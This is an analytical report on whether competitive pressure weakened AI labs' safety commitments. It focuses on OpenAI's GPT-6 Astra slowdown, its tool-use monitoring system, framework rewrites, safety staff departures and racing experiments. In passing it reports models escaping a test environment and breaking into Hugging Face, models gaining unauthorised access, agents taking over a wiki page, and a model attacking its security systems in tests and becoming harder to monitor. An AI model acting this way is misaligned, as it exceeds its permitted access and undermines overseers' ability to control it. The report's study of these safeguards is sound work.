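These results are alarming, but the examples OpenAI published come from only a handful of products, and the definition uses the word "many". The company could have argued that Astra fell just short. It had made a similar argument about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, when it decided that an ambiguous rule on safeguards against misalignment did not apply. With Astra it chose the more restrictive reading, which also covered the risk it had been accused of neglecting in February, a model misbehaving inside the company.

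A Critical rating also has some advertising value. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era", referring to artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches human abilities. A company making that claim loses little by also describing its model as dangerously capable. But OpenAI could have gotten the publicity without stopping any training.

### How much of the delay the threshold caused

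The slowdown had a second cause. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Fried (2026) recalls in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to this incident, not to the rating. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. It covered some of Astra's training, although Astra had played no part in the break-in. The slowdown had also begun before OpenAI knew how good Astra was at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference in the first week of August that the company was "consciously slowing down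 research to enhance security".

The threshold's own effects are easier to see in what happened afterwards. From 7 August OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, whereas for other advanced models it required monitoring only during training and evaluations. It also applied its strictest security rules to all work involving Astra. On 18 August a significant number of research tasks were still waiting to move to environments that met those rules, with safety research due to move first. OpenAI also delayed the release to test its safeguards against misuse, which a break-in by its own models would not obviously have required.

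OpenAI gave both the break-in and Astra's test results as reasons for its slowdown. It kept certain large training runs for future versions of Astra on hold for more than two weeks while it raised the standard for their training environments. OpenAI would probably still have paused if only the break-in had happened. With only the test results, it would still have been obliged to add the extra safeguards, but there is no way to know whether it would have stopped any training for two weeks.

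Other motives may have contributed to the delay. OpenAI was preparing for an expected IPO, and another break-in would have been very expensive. The government had recently forced Anthropic's best models offline and delayed GPT-5.6, so OpenAI also had reason to show officials that it could restrain itself. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the Astra delay. The government does not seem to have asked for this delay, so Astra is better evidence about OpenAI's own rules than GPT-5.6 was.

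California's law on following published frameworks may also have mattered. But it isn't clear that a court could have enforced the duty to halt, because OpenAI had said in May that the Preparedness Framework included practices that go beyond the company's legal obligations.

### What the slowdown cost

OpenAI has not said how much the slowdown cost. It wrote in its August announcement that securing its research had "incurred great cost and delays", but the only figure it gave was for monitoring.

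In the new monitoring system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. When one finds something suspicious, it passes the case to larger automated investigators, which check the model's actions and, where available, its written reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat the safeguards. If a serious breach seems likely, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

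That last rule is strict because doubt leads to a pause, and anyone who wants to continue has to prove the case for doing so. Most decisions in OpenAI's framework leave more to judgement.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for running the models it watches, though this varies widely between tasks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, overstates this as "a fifth of the machine". If running a model during training takes 100 chips, its monitors need about 20 more, or a sixth of the total of 120. Monitoring takes an even smaller share of OpenAI's whole computing budget, because the company also uses chips for work that needs no such monitoring. Even so, a lab short of chips would notice the extra demand, which is ongoing, unlike a two-week pause.

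OpenAI warned that its safeguards would also affect customers, sometimes slowing or stopping legitimate work, including tasks that had little to do with security. ChatGPT users could review a blocked action and continue, but in software connected directly to the model, the task would stop.

The length of the delay is unknown because OpenAI had never announced a release date for Astra. The model came out 27 days after OpenAI first said it was slowing down. OpenAI says it delayed parts of the development and release over "several weeks".

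### The safeguards OpenAI relied on

Some of the protections had clearly improved. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on separate filters and monitoring for the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra did not refuse. At first, it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking functions.

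OpenAI also checked whether Astra would repeat the sort of behaviour that had led to the July break-in. It gave models extremely difficult hacking exercises and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, and OpenAI called it "our most aligned model to date".

This is a striking improvement if Astra behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. One of the main ways to check is to read the model's written reasoning, but Fried reports that OpenAI admitted Astra was harder to monitor this way in tests of whether it could evade oversight. The company called the decline serious, though it said the model still seemed to have trouble hiding the reasoning it needed for complex tasks.

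Three days after the launch, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay gloomier than the September announcement. He wrote that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Pachocki thought that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs shared safety standards, which he wanted governments and outside auditors to enforce.

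He also wrote that the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need to build defences. Kahn calls this circular, since the proposed answer to the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI. A lab could also use this argument to end almost any pause. OpenAI had restarted its large run because it was satisfied with its own new requirements, and nobody outside the company had to agree.

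### What Anthropic and other rivals did

On 14 August, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI announced its pause four days later. Anthropic's models had, however, gained unauthorised access during testing after the company accidentally gave them an internet connection. In November, Anthropic decided to delay a training run to improve security.

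In February Anthropic had justified giving up its pause commitment by describing a careful lab that stops while others press on. Six months later OpenAI was the lab that stopped while Anthropic and others continued. The slowdown did not obviously hurt OpenAI. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that when the company released Astra, it said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones. This shows that a lab can slow down for a few weeks without ruinous consequences, but it is little evidence of what would happen to a lab that paused for a year.

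OpenAI did not announce any use of its competitor clause during these weeks, but rivals' models may still have influenced its judgement that Astra's safeguards were sufficient.

#### Whether Claude Fable 5.1 hurried the launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September (iClarified, *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, 2026). It was strong competition for Astra, which OpenAI released two days later. Anthropic called Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 "the world's most advanced models for coding and knowledge work" and estimated that Fable would cost 25% less than its predecessor for typical use (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026).

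On the day Fable 5.1 came out, OpenAI announced that it had finished judging Astra's safeguards and planned to release the model soon. The timing was probably a coincidence, because OpenAI can't have done the underlying work in response to a launch that same day. Fable 5.1 was also an update to a model that had been on sale for most of the summer, so it was hardly a surprise release. Google and Meta launched models that week too, and Fried, who mentions all three rivals, does not describe Astra as a response to any of them.

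Fable 5.1 could have moved Astra's launch by a few days at most, and no insider has said that it did. Steady competitive pressure is harder to rule out, because it could have affected how long OpenAI was originally willing to wait. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on "market pressures" and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

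The speed with which OpenAI widened access to Astra does suggest impatience. OpenAI first offered the model to a limited set of organisations, but *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reported that only a day later it was reaching business customers and subscribers on plans costing $100 or $200 a month. A day is too short to learn much about a model's safety. The limited first stage may have helped OpenAI manage demand or catch technical faults, but the restriction that mattered for safety was the longer one on advanced hacking.

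### The unfinished rewrite of the framework

In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached Critical. It announced the rewrite on 18 August, eleven days after learning that Astra might already have reached that level, and confirmed the rating two weeks later under the old text. OpenAI broke no rule, because it had not promised to update the framework first. But it had to work out what Critical safeguards should look like while a nearly finished model was waiting for them, which is when a lab has most reason to settle for what it can build quickly.

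The main change OpenAI announced is to cover training as well as release. Under the 2025 text, most safety work leads up to a decision on whether to release a model, and until a model nears Critical, the company has to protect development mainly through security controls. By August, OpenAI had already gone further by requiring the new monitoring for all reinforcement learning with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rated only High. It also wanted stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

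On 28 September, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, they would produce a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and its proposals "initial guidelines". It was still working on a framework to turn such practices into rules.

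OpenAI does not seem to have published a finished version of its new Preparedness Framework that autumn. Its *Safety* news page lists nine posts between 7 October and 9 November, including system cards, a new hacking model and a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, but not the framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, is an overview of its safeguards from training to release. The 2025 framework, including its competitor clause, appears to remain in force.

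It is therefore too early to call the rewrite stricter or looser. OpenAI's announcements point towards stricter rules, and its practice since August has been stricter than its written rules. However, a practice is easier to drop quietly than a published commitment, and a rewrite can remove rules as well as add them, as the 2025 revision did. The duty to halt development at Critical is the rule most worth checking in the next version, because OpenAI now knows how much a halt might set it back. In August, OpenAI did not say whether it would keep that duty or the competitor clause.

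### Departures and dismissals

Several people responsible for safety at OpenAI left around the time of the slowdown. Axios reported that by mid-August the company had recently lost Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist; Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics; and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of its safety teams. Freedman thought more researchers would leave if OpenAI did not pause. If OpenAI's leaders agreed, keeping staff was another reason for the slowdown.

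Criticism of OpenAI continued after the pause. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. The Astra slowdown partly supports that reply. But Robinson knew better than almost anyone how OpenAI turned its test results into public statements, which outsiders depend on to judge whether it keeps its commitments. His complaint about the culture is therefore serious, even though it doesn't identify a rule that OpenAI broke.

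On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, the external evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

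Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it ought to know. Outsiders can't decide who was right without knowing what information the three shared and what OpenAI had authorised METR to receive. Neither account cites a rival's release as a cause. But if other employees conclude that they could lose their jobs for being candid with evaluators, outside testing will become less informative even if OpenAI's framework doesn't change.

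There was already some reason to worry about disclosure. Kahn reported that, in the week Astra launched, evidence emerged that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki in another incident, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

On 16 November, five weeks after announcing the dismissals, OpenAI began giving outside evaluators closer access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first groups to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover discussions with employees, dispute resolution and publication of results.

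## What the cases and outside assessments show together

The oldest case, Google's response to ChatGPT, is the best evidence that a rival's surprise release weakened a lab's safety work. A Google director then suggested a lower standard for fairness, and Google's reviewers lost their say over the launch of Bard. No later case is as convincing, and several labs loosened their commitments without any known surprise from a rival.

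The table shows the number of days between the rival's release and the lab's response. The last column rates the evidence that the release caused the change.

| Case | Rival's release | Days to response | Weakening or tightening | Lab's stated reason | Evidence of cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, 2023 | ChatGPT | 111 to launch; changes to reviews began within weeks | Lower fairness standard, narrower role for reviewers | Bard was an experiment | Strong |
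| GPT-4o, 2024 | None; Google had a scheduled event | Launched one day before it | Shorter testing | Denied cutting corners | None for a shock, moderate for steady pressure |
| OpenAI after R1, 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 7 to promise of earlier releases, 85 to new framework | Several softer obligations, competitor clause | A new competitor; for the framework, experience and a growing number of labs | Strong for release dates, weak for the framework |
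| GPT-5.2, 2025 | Gemini 3 | 23 | No proven weakening | Denied responding to Google | Moderate for an earlier launch, weak for less testing |
| Four disputed launches, 2025–26 | No known shock | – | Less disclosure, an ignored limit, narrower readings | The rules did not require more | Very weak |
| Anthropic's pause commitment, 2026 | No known shock | – | Softer obligation, more disclosure | Competition, ambiguous thresholds, hostile politics | Weak for a shock, strong for steady pressure |
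| OpenAI after Mythos, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | Wider access for vetted defenders | Defenders need the tools | Moderate for timing, weak for content |
| Astra, 2026 | No known shock | – | Tightening: paused training, added safeguards | Its own test results and a break-in | None |

ChatGPT, R1 and Gemini 3 clearly surprised a rival lab, and Mythos may have. Only ChatGPT demonstrably led to weaker safety work. R1 led Altman to promise earlier releases and Gemini 3 probably moved a launch date, but there is no good evidence that either caused a lab to test less or loosen a rule. GPT-4o, the four disputed launches and Anthropic's rewrite all involved some weakening of commitments without a known surprise.

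These cases can't show how often either thing happens, because they are known mostly through leaks, complaints and announcements. The evidence on Bard is strong largely because so much leaked, and nobody has leaked anything comparable about GPT-5.2. So some of the "weak" ratings may only mean that outsiders know little.

ChatGPT was also an unusual shock. It threatened Google's main business, and Google had no published safety framework to limit its response. Either fact could explain why the effect was so large, and one case isn't enough to separate them.

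### Testing time

A rival's surprise release should affect testing time first, because a lab can cut it immediately. Labs seldom publish how long they tested a model, however. Most of the figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of system cards and evaluators' reports by the blogger miclchen, and from a survey of labs in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

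| Model | Released | Testers | Published evaluation window |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | OpenAI's testers | Six months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI's own team | One week, or nine days by another account |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | The external evaluator with the longest access | More than two weeks, at most three |
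| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | Eight days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | The external evaluator with the longest access | More than two weeks, at most three |

The big drop in published testing windows came between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Since then the windows have stayed between about one and three weeks, although labs have been releasing models more often. The windows aren't directly comparable, because the table mixes testing by a lab's own staff with testing by outsiders, and tests for biological weapons with tests for autonomy.

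METR is the only evaluator with two roughly comparable figures for testing time, and that time shrank. It received a first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and had preliminary results 22 days later. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had preliminary findings after 10 days.

The shorter test may have been enough, because METR could build on its earlier work and was asking whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) calls the GPT-5 assessment "a big step forward" in judging whether a new model or its near successors could cause a catastrophe.

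METR's dates also rule out the explanation that OpenAI hurried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max out in reply to Google's Gemini 3. METR published its evaluation of the model on 19 November, the day after Gemini 3's release, but it had received the model on 4 November and had preliminary findings by the 14th. Gemini 3 can't have cut the evaluation short, because METR had largely finished it before Gemini 3 came out.

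The figures for 2026 are less informative. The Future of Life Institute asked only for the longest access that any external evaluator had, in bands about a week wide, so a lab could halve the time it gave every other tester without changing its answer. The index has no figure for Anthropic. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after the company had begun using the model widely, so even a long testing period before public release would have come too late to catch a danger from that internal use.

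Labs may also be inviting outside evaluators in less often. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists six evaluations done in partnership with developers in 2025, but only two between January and late September 2026. None falls in the seven months between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. The list understates METR's work, since METR also tested Mythos Preview before its announcement in April. METR also designed its November 2025 assessment to cover the following six months of likely progress, which may explain much of the seven-month gap.

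Overall, the figures since mid-2024 show no steady decline, but they are too few to rule one out.

### Thresholds

Labs have tightened some thresholds and loosened others. In 2025 OpenAI made its Critical level for hacking easier to reach and its Critical level for AI research harder to reach. In 2026 Anthropic abolished the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, while Google DeepMind added a tier of lower thresholds. This suggests that the changes came partly from learning, since competition gives labs little reason to make a threshold stricter.

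Thresholds for AI research are an exception, because both OpenAI and Anthropic raised theirs. Labs have a strong commercial interest in using models to speed up their own research, and they would lose a great deal if crossing a threshold forced them to stop. Both labs gave technical reasons for at least some of their changes, and no evidence connects the changes to a particular rival's release. Still, it is suspicious that both raised their thresholds in the area where restrictions would hurt them most.

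Vague thresholds also make changes hard to see. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and that many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". They argue that an explicit limit makes any weakening visible. Google's fairness score for Bard is an example, since anyone can tell when a number falls.

### Obligations

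The evidence on the labs' obligations is less mixed. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some had made their obligations depend on what competitors did.

Learning alone seems unlikely to explain this, because labs that had learned from experience might be expected to make at least some of their pause pledges firmer. A single shock doesn't explain it either, because OpenAI published its revision in April 2025 and Anthropic published its own ten months later, after a year of internal work. Steady competitive pressure fits best, and Anthropic named competition among its reasons for the change.

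One reviewer blamed Anthropic for having "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's example may well influence later revisions, but it can't have caused OpenAI's, which came earlier.

The labs' later actions are more encouraging than their written commitments. After the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra and Anthropic postponed a training run, each by a matter of weeks, even though both had weakened those commitments.

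### What outside assessors measured

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest of the outside assessments. Its staff gathered public documents on nine companies and sent them a 35-question survey, which five companies answered. The staff sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, from safety frameworks to whistleblower protection. Seven researchers and governance experts then graded the areas they knew best. Each decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale that runs to 4.3, and Mistral came last with 0.33.

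The overall scores are weak evidence of whether commitments weakened. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous summer, Anthropic scored 2.64, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76. A year later all three scores were slightly higher, with OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01, even though the reviewers were accusing the companies of retreating. The institute had changed its indicators in between, so small differences are meaningless. It also grades many things besides promises, such as watermarks and the military use of AI.

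Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks and several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights. These are good reasons to treat the grades as the opinions of informed critics. The finding about pause pledges depends less on the reviewers' views, because anyone can compare the frameworks. The texts plainly support that finding for Anthropic. OpenAI still has a duty to halt development at the Critical level, so it has weakened its obligations but not abandoned them all.

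*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies that had signed the voluntary AI commitments the White House began collecting in July 2023. It split eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point wherever a company's own publications showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

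A zero may only mean that a company didn't disclose what it had done, since most of the commitments didn't require it to publish anything. A yes-or-no indicator also measures haste poorly. A company could earn the point for internal testing however long the testing took, so OpenAI could score highest in a period that includes its one-week test of GPT-4o. The scores also count only evidence available by the end of 2024, three weeks before DeepSeek released R1.

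Stelling and colleagues examined the frameworks most closely, with 780 scores. The median company scored 18%, and a company that combined the best practice of all twelve would have scored 54%, so labs could improve a lot by copying one another. They also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. This agrees with the Future of Life Institute's finding, but the two are not independent, because Stelling and colleagues did their research at SaferAI and the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its section on frameworks.

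None of these assessments can isolate the effect of a rival's surprise release. That would require knowing what a lab intended just before the release and what it did afterwards, but the assessors scored whatever the lab had published by a certain date. A half-yearly index can show that a pledge disappeared in the previous six months, but rivals will have released several models in that time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an assessment of how much companies disclose, took a year to complete. The assessors also have no comparison group, because every leading lab they grade faces much the same competition.

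Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six ways of governing AI, including labs' voluntary commitments, and ran into a similar difficulty. The arrangements for the most capable systems also tended to have the weakest institutions, so Rost could not tell which of the two caused their problems. He warns that six cases can reveal a pattern but not establish its cause.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, blames competition. He told Fortune (2025) that even companies with the best intentions have an incentive "to always rush out new products before the competitor does". He may be right, but this is his interpretation, and the index doesn't test it. The word "always" also fits steady pressure better than the effect of a surprise release.

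### How easily a coincidence can look like a cause

A policy change can closely follow a rival's release by chance. Suppose that rivals make 12 major releases a year at random times and a lab changes its policy on a random date. The average number of releases in the 30 days before the change is 12 × 30/365, or about 0.99. The probability that there were none is e^(−0.99), or 37%. So there is a 63% chance that at least one release came in the 30 days before the change, even though no release influenced it.

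In general the probability is 1 − e^(−*rd*/365), where *r* is the number of releases a year and *d* the number of days.

| Releases a year | Within 7 days | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 15% | 39% |
| 4 | 7% | 28% | 63% |
| 12 | 21% | 63% | 95% |
| 24 | 37% | 86% | Over 99% |

A policy change that comes soon after a rival's release is only weak evidence that the release caused it. Even if every change caused by a release comes within 30 days, at 12 releases a year a change with some other cause would still have a 63% chance of falling within 30 days after a release. Seeing that timing therefore multiplies the odds of a causal link by only 1.6, which would raise a starting probability of 50% to 61%.

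All four disputed launches came within 30 days after a rival's release. With rivals making 24 releases a year, four launches timed independently of them would all fall within 30 days after a release 55% of the time.

Two safety framework updates in April 2026 were probably not reactions to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, despite their timing. Anthropic announced the model on the 7th. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's new framework bears the same date, and Google DeepMind's revision followed ten days later. Meta can hardly have written a framework in a day, and Google knew about Mythos beforehand because it was a launch partner. The institute mentions a more plausible reason for the timing, which is that legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union were approaching.

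Neither releases nor policy changes happen at random. Releases come in bunches, which leaves more quiet weeks and makes a chance match less likely than the table suggests. But labs often publish policy changes alongside their own launches, as OpenAI did the day before it released o3, and they tend to launch models at about the same time as their rivals, so a match becomes more likely.

Counting only releases that surprised the lab makes coincidental matches much less likely. If there are two such releases a year, the chance that a policy change follows one within 30 days by coincidence falls to 15%. But researchers have to decide which releases count before they look at the policy changes, or their reasoning will be circular.

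### Experiments and studies of racing

Studies of other kinds of races can show whether people become less careful under competitive pressure, but not what OpenAI or Google did.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever had gone further by the end won a prize worth far more than the payment for any round.

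Choosing Unsafe also raised the risk that the winner would lose everything. That risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds and won had a 30% chance of ending up with nothing.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data from 338 participants supported neither. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

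The more interesting results came from exploratory analysis, which is more likely to turn up chance patterns. People were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. When the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The coefficients suggest that players who had just chosen Unsafe were slightly less likely to choose it again if they were behind.

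All the participants were racing, so the experiment can't show that racing made them less careful than they would have been alone. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas a dangerous AI model could harm people who had no part in the decision. And the players mainly reacted to an opponent's recklessness. A release shock tells a lab that its rival is ahead, but the rival may have been perfectly careful. If labs behave like these players, they should worry more about a rival that skips its tests than about one that has simply built a better model. (Han's funding came partly from the Future of Life Institute, which also publishes the safety index.)

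In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied the real work of structural biologists, who determine the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database that includes objective measures of each structure's quality. Being first matters a lot for a scientist's career. Hill and Stein used what biologists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract, then compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

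The promising projects were 60% more likely to involve a race with another team. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, and the projects' quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Important proteins might simply be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein looked at scientists with less reason to race, in publicly funded groups whose task was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists. In these groups, the link between a project's promise and poor quality was weaker, as one would expect if competition was the cause. In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein also randomly varied how competitive researchers believed a project to be. Those who expected more competition worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

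Hill and Stein's work on scientists is much better evidence of cause than anything available about AI labs, and it supports steady competitive pressure as the explanation. In their model, scientists can't see how far their rivals have got, and they hurry because somebody might publish first, even without a surprise announcement.

The result would suggest that AI labs rush their most important models the most. GPT-4o fits that prediction, but Astra doesn't, because OpenAI delayed it despite considering it its most capable model. Biologists also have less reason for caution, because a poor protein structure doesn't enable cyberattacks. Other teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by redoing the work, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971. An AI lab can also improve its safeguards after a launch, but it can't undo an attack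 or recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### What a better test would need

A convincing test would use records that labs already have or could easily keep: dated drafts of their safety frameworks, planned model release dates, and logs of when each tester got access to which version.

Researchers would use forecasts that staff had written beforehand to decide which rival releases had surprised which labs. They would then compare each lab's plans from the day before the release with what the lab eventually did. Since plans often change anyway, they would make the same comparison for labs that had expected the release.

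As an invented example, suppose a surprised lab planned 20 days of outside testing and allowed 12, while a lab that wasn't surprised planned 20 and allowed 18. If two of the eight days the surprised lab cut were ordinary slippage, as at the other lab, the shock accounts for the remaining six. If both labs had planned only 12 days from the start and kept to their plans, the shock would have had no effect, and steady pressure would be a better explanation for the short tests.

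With access to drafts, researchers could run a similar check on thresholds and obligations. They could see whether a lab had already written a looser rule before its rival's release, which nobody outside OpenAI can currently do for the competitor clause and R1. They could also count how many rules labs loosened in the 30 days before rivals' releases and in the 30 days after. If the timing were coincidental, the two counts should be about equal, so a clearly higher count after releases would be hard to attribute to chance.

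Even with perfect records, researchers would need years to answer the question. If two releases a year each surprise three or four labs, researchers get only six to eight observations annually, and one unusual launch could change the result.

METR has published the dates on which it received versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and other evaluators could start doing the same now where their agreements with labs allow it. The planned dates are harder to get but matter most, because without them outsiders can't tell whether a lab planned ten days of testing all along or cut the time to ten days because of a rival's launch.

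## How a single lab can write commitments that hold

It is hard for a lab to write a safety framework that will survive a rival's release. The lab may drop a rigid promise before it ever applies, as Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, while a flexible promise can be kept without changing anything the lab does.

In 2024, Hermle and Leicht argued that labs will discard these policies once they become inconvenient. Some of the labs' later actions support this argument. Anthropic gave up the pause once its leaders thought it might soon apply, and OpenAI deleted its promise to test fine-tuned models after it had reportedly stopped keeping it.

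Labs have kept inconvenient rules when the inconvenience was limited. By Karnofsky's account, Anthropic invested in its filters against jailbreaks largely because its old policy called for something like them. OpenAI applied its rules to Astra although this delayed the model. The pause that Anthropic abandoned, by contrast, might have lasted years. So a lab is more likely to keep a rule that delays it by weeks than one that delays it by years, especially if getting out of the rule is slow and public. Such rules can't deal with a model that would take years to make safe, but they can protect testing time, which a lab could otherwise cut as soon as a rival surprises it.

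### How Google DeepMind and Meta changed their wording

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) covered models that approach a Critical Capability Level before their safeguards are ready. In that case, the lab "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take other steps to ensure that the model never reached that level without safeguards. This did not quite commit the lab to a hold, because it could take another step instead, such as more precise testing.

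In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote only that its response "may involve" a hold. It removed that sentence from its section on response plans in September, and the April 2026 version has no equivalent. The lab still promises not to release a model that has reached a threshold until "the appropriate governance function", which it doesn't name, finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google DeepMind could delay a launch under this rule, but outsiders would have trouble showing that the rule required it to.

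The February 2025 version also contained a very broad competitor clause, in which Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Read literally, this made the whole framework optional. The lab published this version 15 days after DeepSeek released R1, but the timing can be explained without R1, because the lab had aimed since May 2024 to put its framework into practice by early 2025 and the Paris summit was days away.

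Google DeepMind dropped that sentence in September 2025 and added narrower comparisons with rivals' models. It now weighs what similar public models can do, and it may accept weaker protection against theft than it recommends, for example if that protection matches the security of other models with similar abilities.

A smaller edit by Google DeepMind makes that comparison more worrying. In February 2025, the lab said it might adjust its recommended security if its model was no more capable than widely available ones that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". By April 2026, it could do so if the other models were public and had weaker security, whether or not they had demonstrably contributed to such risks.

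Meta changed its headline measures more visibly. Its *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) set the measure "Stop development" for a model at the Critical threshold and "Do not release" for one at High. In April 2026, Meta changed these to "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations", according to the change log in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

The Future of Life Institute counts Meta among the labs that weakened or voided their pause pledges, but Meta changed its labels more than the conditions attached to them. Its old rule stopped development only until Meta had identified adequate mitigations, and it allowed Meta to release a High model once mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate. Meta now promises to continue developing a Critical model only after it has implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. If Meta follows this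 rule, it is stricter than the old one. However, the table summarising Meta's thresholds lists a looser condition for further development, which is only that catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

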